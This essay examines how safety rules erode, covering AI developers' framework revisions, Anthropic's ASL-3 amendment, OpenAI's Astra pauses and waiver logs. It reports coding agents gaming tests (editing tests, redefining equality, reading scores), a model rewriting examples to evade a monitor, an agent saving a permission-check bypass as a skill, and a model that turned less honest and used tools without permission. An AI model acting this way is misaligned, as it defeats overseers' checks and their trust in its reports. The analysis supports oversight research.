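An AI coding agent that can't make a program pass a test may change the test. It may instead write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Developers call both behaviours reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing the task.

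*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where it could usually see how METR scored its work, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In one case, when asked to make a program faster, o3 searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already computed, and returned it. It also interfered with the timing.

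*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating more cleanly. It alters the tests in existing programming problems so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions has to fail, so every pass counts as cheating. On one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. Some models edited the tests. Others left the test file unchanged and relaxed the check by redefining "equal" for the objects they returned, so that any comparison with the expected answer came out true.

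Newer models do somewhat better. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems and Opus 4.6 on 45%. With instructions not to cheat, the rates fell to 20% and 37.5%. These rates suggest how often an agent will game a check that it can't honestly satisfy, a situation where a human team might ask for a relaxation. They don't describe everyday work, since most problems have honest solutions.

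Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. If agents write most of the code at a laboratory, they also write many of its tests, training tasks and monitoring tools. An agent that widens an exception to make a test pass has relaxed a rule without being asked, and it may report only that the test now passes. Human reviewers will often miss this. OpenAI's *chain of thought monitoring* calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a highly skilled programmer.

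A second model can do some of the checking. Anthropic tested part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, and it caught about 90% of them. In another test, Mythos Preview rewrote examples that the monitor had reliably caught, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of the rewritten examples scored below the threshold for a serious problem. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

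In one of the examples that the monitor missed, the training task's instructions described the shortcut as allowed. Developers sometimes write such permissions on purpose, so that a model that takes the shortcut doesn't learn that breaking rules pays. The monitor may have been right that the model broke no rule, but someone had to notice that the instructions had relaxed the rule.

A shortcut can also outlast the task that produced it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that gets past a permission check, succeeds at its task and saves the method as a reusable skill. Later agents may use that skill without anyone having seen the original decision to get past the check. The survey calls an update "safety-property erosion" if it weakens a reliable constraint while the system gets better at its tasks. The better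 results make the loss harder to notice, as happened with GPT-4o.

### Which signals would have worked

Three signals could prompt someone to ask for approval. A tool can flag any edit to the check, as software companies do when they protect their tests. An organisation can keep a list of who relies on each property and notify them of changes that might affect it. It can also require whoever makes a change to state what the change newly permits. The judgements below about which signals would have caught each case are speculative.

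| Case | Edit to the check | List of who relies on the property | Statement of what is newly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's keys | No | Probably | Probably not |
| 737 MAX | No | Probably | Yes |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Possibly | No | No |
| Grok's instructions | Yes, if nobody could bypass it | No | No |
| Reasoning shown to graders | Only if it covered each grader's inputs | Possibly | No |
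| Contractors without filters | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Agents that game tests | Only if they edit the tests | No | No |

Flagging edits to the check is the easiest of the three, because a computer can do it without understanding the change. It works best where the rule is in a known file, as with Grok. It would have missed the two most damaging cases, because Roeckx's edit to the random number generator and Boeing's enlargement of a flight-control function changed the system but not the check. A broad definition of "check" might have caught GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward, which changed how OpenAI judged the model in training, but it would also flag most of a laboratory's ordinary work.

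A list of who relies on a property helps when the person making the change can't see its effects. If Roeckx had been required to notify the people who maintained SSH, one of them might have asked where the random data would now come from. Boeing's list would have included the FAA's certification engineers and the people there responsible for pilot training. A list doesn't help much with chatbot flattery, because everyone who uses a chatbot relies on its honesty and nobody in particular represents them.

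The required statement would have been most useful at Boeing, where anyone who read "One failed sensor can now move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, repeatedly, in ordinary flight" would probably have asked about the hazard rating. At Anthropic, "anyone whose conversations carry this label can use the model without the biological filters" might have led someone to count the people with the label. But the statement depends on its author understanding the change. Roeckx effectively wrote one when he told the mailing list that the pool might receive less entropy, and he was wrong about how much. The engineers who exposed Claude's reasoning could not have declared a change they didn't know they had made.

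A guarantee can weaken without anyone knowing, so someone has to keep testing it directly. Redwood Research's two checks test the graders this way, and tests that a coding agent can't see or edit check the agent's work. Bello tested Debian's guarantee by accident when he generated many primes and noticed that some were identical.

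## Whether approval and disclosure hold back weakening in practice

When an AI developer rewrites its safety framework, its leaders know they are changing the rules, someone with authority approves the new text, and the company publishes it. If approval and disclosure restrain weakening anywhere, they should do so here.

### How much of a revision companies report

For *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and coded 710 commitments, counting any statement in which a company takes on a practice, whether it says "must" or only "may".

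A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how strongly it binds them;
- what the company will disclose;
- what follows from a given result.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. A change is silent if the account does not even mention the group of commitments that the changed one belongs to. Many changes fall in between, and Zhu calls these partially announced. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need improving, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft described this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".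 A reader learns that the timetable changed, but not that the discussions may become less frequent. A partially announced change counts as silent only under the strict reading, not the lenient one.

Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies fully announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. So 252 changes (64%) were silent on the strict reading, which counts partial announcements as silent, and 118 (30%) on the lenient reading, which doesn't. The other four revisions are all from xAI, which published no account of them. Zhu leaves their 88 material changes out of both rates. Counting them as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

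Some of the silent changes are substantial. OpenAI's first framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. The second version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item changelog omits the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz had already warned readers not to rely on that changelog. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it fell behind on its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this general promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", although it kept a narrower promise to pause training in some cases. Zhu found no mention of the replacement in Anthropic's changelog.

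Meta openly recorded one of the plainest relaxations in the collection. It wrote in its changelog that the response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

### Which way the changes go

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or to a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counts a commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another as weakened, which matches the definition of a relaxation used for the logging rule. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

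These figures leave out 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the weakening share would fall to 48%. That assumption is too generous, because new statements about what a company "may" do also count as additions. Still, the frameworks have gained a good deal, so the 75% figure doesn't show that they have become weaker overall.

Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the general area of the change about as often in both cases, but they were less likely to make clear that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one.

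The statistical evidence for this gap is weaker than Zhu's test suggests. The test gives about a 2% probability that a difference this large would arise by chance, but it treats every change as independent, and changes in the same revision share a changelog, probably written by the same people. Zhu recognises this problem when comparing different kinds of account and uses another test there. Comparing weakenings with strengthenings within each revision avoids some of the problem. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, and a result at least this strong would occur about 3.5% of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way. However, four of the eight revisions contained four or fewer strengthenings.

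Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe the new measures they worked on.

### Redlines and a duty to list every change

Longer explanations don't seem to make disclosure much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy was more than 14,000 words long, yet 58 of the 86 material changes still counted as undisclosed on the strict reading. Anthropic explained why it was loosening its promises but never mentioned, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies that published more separate items tended to leave less out, but eight revisions are too few to be confident of this.

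Anthropic published a redline, which marks every edit, for five of the eight revisions in Zhu's collection. Zhu therefore counts these five as having no silent changes, and checked that assumption on one of them, the update from version 3.0 to 3.1. Five of its 61 commitments were changed or new, and the redline marked all five. On the strict reading, someone who relied on Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed two of them.

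But a redline doesn't separate changes of substance from changes of wording, and Zhu found that Anthropic published nothing stating the direction of two of the five changes. A redline would also have been nearly useless for version 3.0, because almost every line is new in a complete rewrite. A plain list of changes is most valuable for revisions like that.

Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A company can satisfy California's duty to justify a change, or the EU's duty to record one, with a single sentence about a whole group of commitments. The five revisions completed after California's law took effect were no more transparent than the three before it, with 67% of changes silent compared with 60%, though the sample is very small.

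The company would still decide which changes to list, so it could leave out an awkward one by calling it immaterial. That would be risky, because anyone with both versions could find the omission. The EU's AI Office, which receives every update, could check the lists itself. The duty would not require companies to get permission for a relaxation, so it would restrain them only if customers, employees or regulators reacted to what they read.

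### How far to trust the count

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks. Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's two revisions supplied 165 of the 392 changes. On the strict reading, 62% of Anthropic's changes were coded as silent, compared with 66% of everyone else's, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But all the coders could share a bias that agreement between them would not reveal.

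Two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and almost always agreed with Zhu about which changes were material. They agreed less on the most important judgement, whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. Their scores there were 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, while the strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to quote.

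The strict rate also depends on how finely one divides a document. It falls to 49% if a whole section counts as announced whenever the company announced any change in it. Nobody has made the same count for nuclear operators or aircraft manufacturers, so 64% might be normal.

### Commitments too vague to weaken

Zhu's method can't detect a company loosening its practice while the wording stays the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found many sentences that would allow this. They scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted each of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible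 standard.

Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. These phrases leave S, one of the two sets used for the logging rule, without a clear boundary. If a framework commits a company to pause "as appropriate", its managers can decide that a pause isn't appropriate this time without relaxing the written commitment, so there is nothing to approve or disclose.

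Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time "without clear justification". They argue that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible adaptation from weakening. Zhu draws an example from their work: Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold used to refer to a substantial acceleration in progress, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. The newer version refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind described its definitions as "sharpened", but an outsider would now find it harder to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

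The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The benchmark also comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Still, they conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools for managing risk than as commitments outsiders can hold a company to. Zhu reaches a similar conclusion by a different route.

### Eight days in May 2025

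Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 is a useful test because the company gave both a redline and a reason. The ASL-3 Security Standard is the part of its policy that protects against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The only insiders it had excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company whom a government had recruited or coerced. The amendment excluded all state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated insiders" acting for anyone else. Eight days later, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

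Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The standard had to address two dangers. The first was that a model might help people with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological ones. Anthropic argued that many people would need access to an unguarded model for this to happen, and that they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's refusals, than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing the model would therefore add little risk. The second danger was a model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic expected the harm to come mainly from AI sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

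Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after the activation. He pointed out that "sophisticated insiders" included any employee with access to systems that process model weights, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how many people that was. It could be a large share of the technical staff. Outside criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so he doubted that a standard that excluded those employees could protect well against outside attackers either. He also rejected both of Anthropic's arguments about theft, replying that a model stolen for its commercial value could spread to people who wanted weapons, and that a careless or hostile developer could use a stolen research model to speed up its own work.

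Greenblatt also objected to the timing. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If the company's defences met the new standard but not the old one, it might have been breaking its own policy before the amendment. Greenblatt didn't claim that this had happened. Anthropic could have complied by using temporary measures, for instance, or by reaching its decision about the model only after changing the standard, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

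The timing could have an innocent explanation. People read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it, and may then find that it requires protection the danger doesn't justify. Greenblatt accepts that a reasonable company might sometimes weaken a rule at the last minute for this reason. He thinks such changes should count as somewhat bad by default, because they leave outsiders no time to object, and Anthropic had not explained why it made the change when it did. He does not think the immediate danger was great, and he credits Anthropic with publishing the comparison that made his criticism possible.

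The board's formal approval and a changelog entry made the relaxation visible, and Zhu counts no silent changes in the revision, but neither showed that the relaxation was justified. The entry refers to a "relatively small number of employees" but gives no figure, and the published record doesn't show whether the directors asked for one. The directors could also have required public notice. If changes had taken effect 30 days after publication, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard at first, use temporary measures or release Opus 4 later. Any of these might have been burdensome, but the burden would have given the company a reason to reconsider its standard earlier.

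### When the schedule gave way

OpenAI's decisions between August and October 2026 are the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards for a model at the Critical level, the higher of its two danger levels, even during development. On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and that it would slow the model's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to delaying its own model over such concerns.

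OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The attack on Hugging Face had shown that OpenAI's test environments were too weak. The company moved its most capable models to stricter environments and expanded its monitoring, which now adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and work on products continued.

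OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, the company's previous model, run without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training reached the outside chatbot. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

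OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, instead of lowering its standard or shipping the model with a warning. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had become less honest with users about what it had done. It had also become more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

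These decisions count against the view that a company will always rewrite a safety rule once the rule becomes burdensome. The company also acted alone. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

Of these decisions, though, only the delay to Astra's development clearly followed from a rule written in advance. When OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, it was still writing the security requirements it would later have to meet, so it had no settled rule to relax. OpenAI has described its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which might have annoyed customers as well as endangered them, in two ways. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the normal course of business, because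 the model would not have been good for users. In November OpenAI used it as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards. Both may be true, but a company gives up less by withholding a disappointing product than a good one.

All this also happened within three months of a public disaster, with politicians and journalists watching, and each pause in training lasted only a few weeks. OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public learned on 23 October that training had restarted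 three weeks earlier.

OpenAI has since drawn up a more formal approval process for training runs. Mowshowitz notes that it names the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, and provides for recorded dissents. All three are senior managers, and he would like the board and technical staff to have a veto too.

### What outsiders can't see

Published revisions and public pauses are a biased sample. Outsiders see the relaxations that companies wrote into a policy and the cases where holding to a standard made news, but they rarely see requests that an approver refused or exceptions that nobody wrote down.

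The number of relaxations a company publishes doesn't show whether approval stopped most of the weakening, stopped none of it, or was mostly bypassed. Suppose three companies each publish ten relaxations in a year. At the first, staff asked for ten and got them all. At the second, they asked for 40 and the approvers refused 30. At the third, they asked for ten, got them all, and quietly made 30 more exceptions without asking.

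Even the number of refusals would be hard to interpret. If approvers are known to be strict, teams may repair their systems without asking for an exception, so a good procedure could produce very few refusals. Evidence from other fields has the same problem. NASA's managers approved the waivers that let Challenger fly, but nobody has counted the requests that similar reviews discouraged, and DORA's surveys of software teams did not separate proposals to loosen a rule from ordinary changes.

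### What a waiver log would show

The most useful new evidence would be a published log of every request to relax a safety rule, including those refused or withdrawn. Here is an invented example for the rule that a system must log every action.

| Request | Reason given | Decision | Expiry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave retries out of the log | Too many entries | Granted | 90 days | Renewed twice for the same reason |
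| Skip the logging test for one release | Deadline | Refused | None | Team repaired the logger and released six days late |
| Act without a log during an outage | Intrusion in progress | Granted | End of the outage | Team reconstructed all entries the next day |
| Raise the tolerance to 5 in 10,000 | Test fails at random | Withdrawn | None | Team found and repaired the fault |

The revised rule shows only the exemption for retries. The log also records two occasions when the team repaired the system after failing to get a relaxation, which is the best evidence that approval did some good. It also records a temporary permission that became permanent. Two renewals for the same reason are a warning sign, however senior the person who signed them.

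Logs from several companies over several years would allow better comparisons. If approval restrains weakening, teams should repair their systems more often when relaxing a rule needs outside approval than when relaxing a similar rule doesn't. If deadlines drive relaxations, requests and approvals should cluster just before releases. The outcomes would show whether approved relaxations led to more incidents than the approvers had expected.

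A log omits any exceptions that nobody recorded, so someone independent would also have to compare it with the systems themselves. If an assessor checked 100 randomly chosen systems and found no unrecorded exceptions, the share of all systems with one would probably be below 3%. Finding ten would be good reason to distrust the log.

Nuclear operators already send their regulator regular summaries of the changes they approved themselves. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. It also provides for quarterly reports to the board on possible breaches, but it doesn't require Anthropic to publish the reviews or the reports.

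Companies could fairly object to publishing every entry immediately, because an attacker could use an entry about a security exception to find the gap. They could delay those entries until they had closed the gap, or show them to an assessor who published only the totals. A harder problem is that staff who expect a request to embarrass the company may stop making requests and go ahead without approval. The log would then look better as the rule became weaker, and only the assessor's checks of the systems would reveal the weakening.
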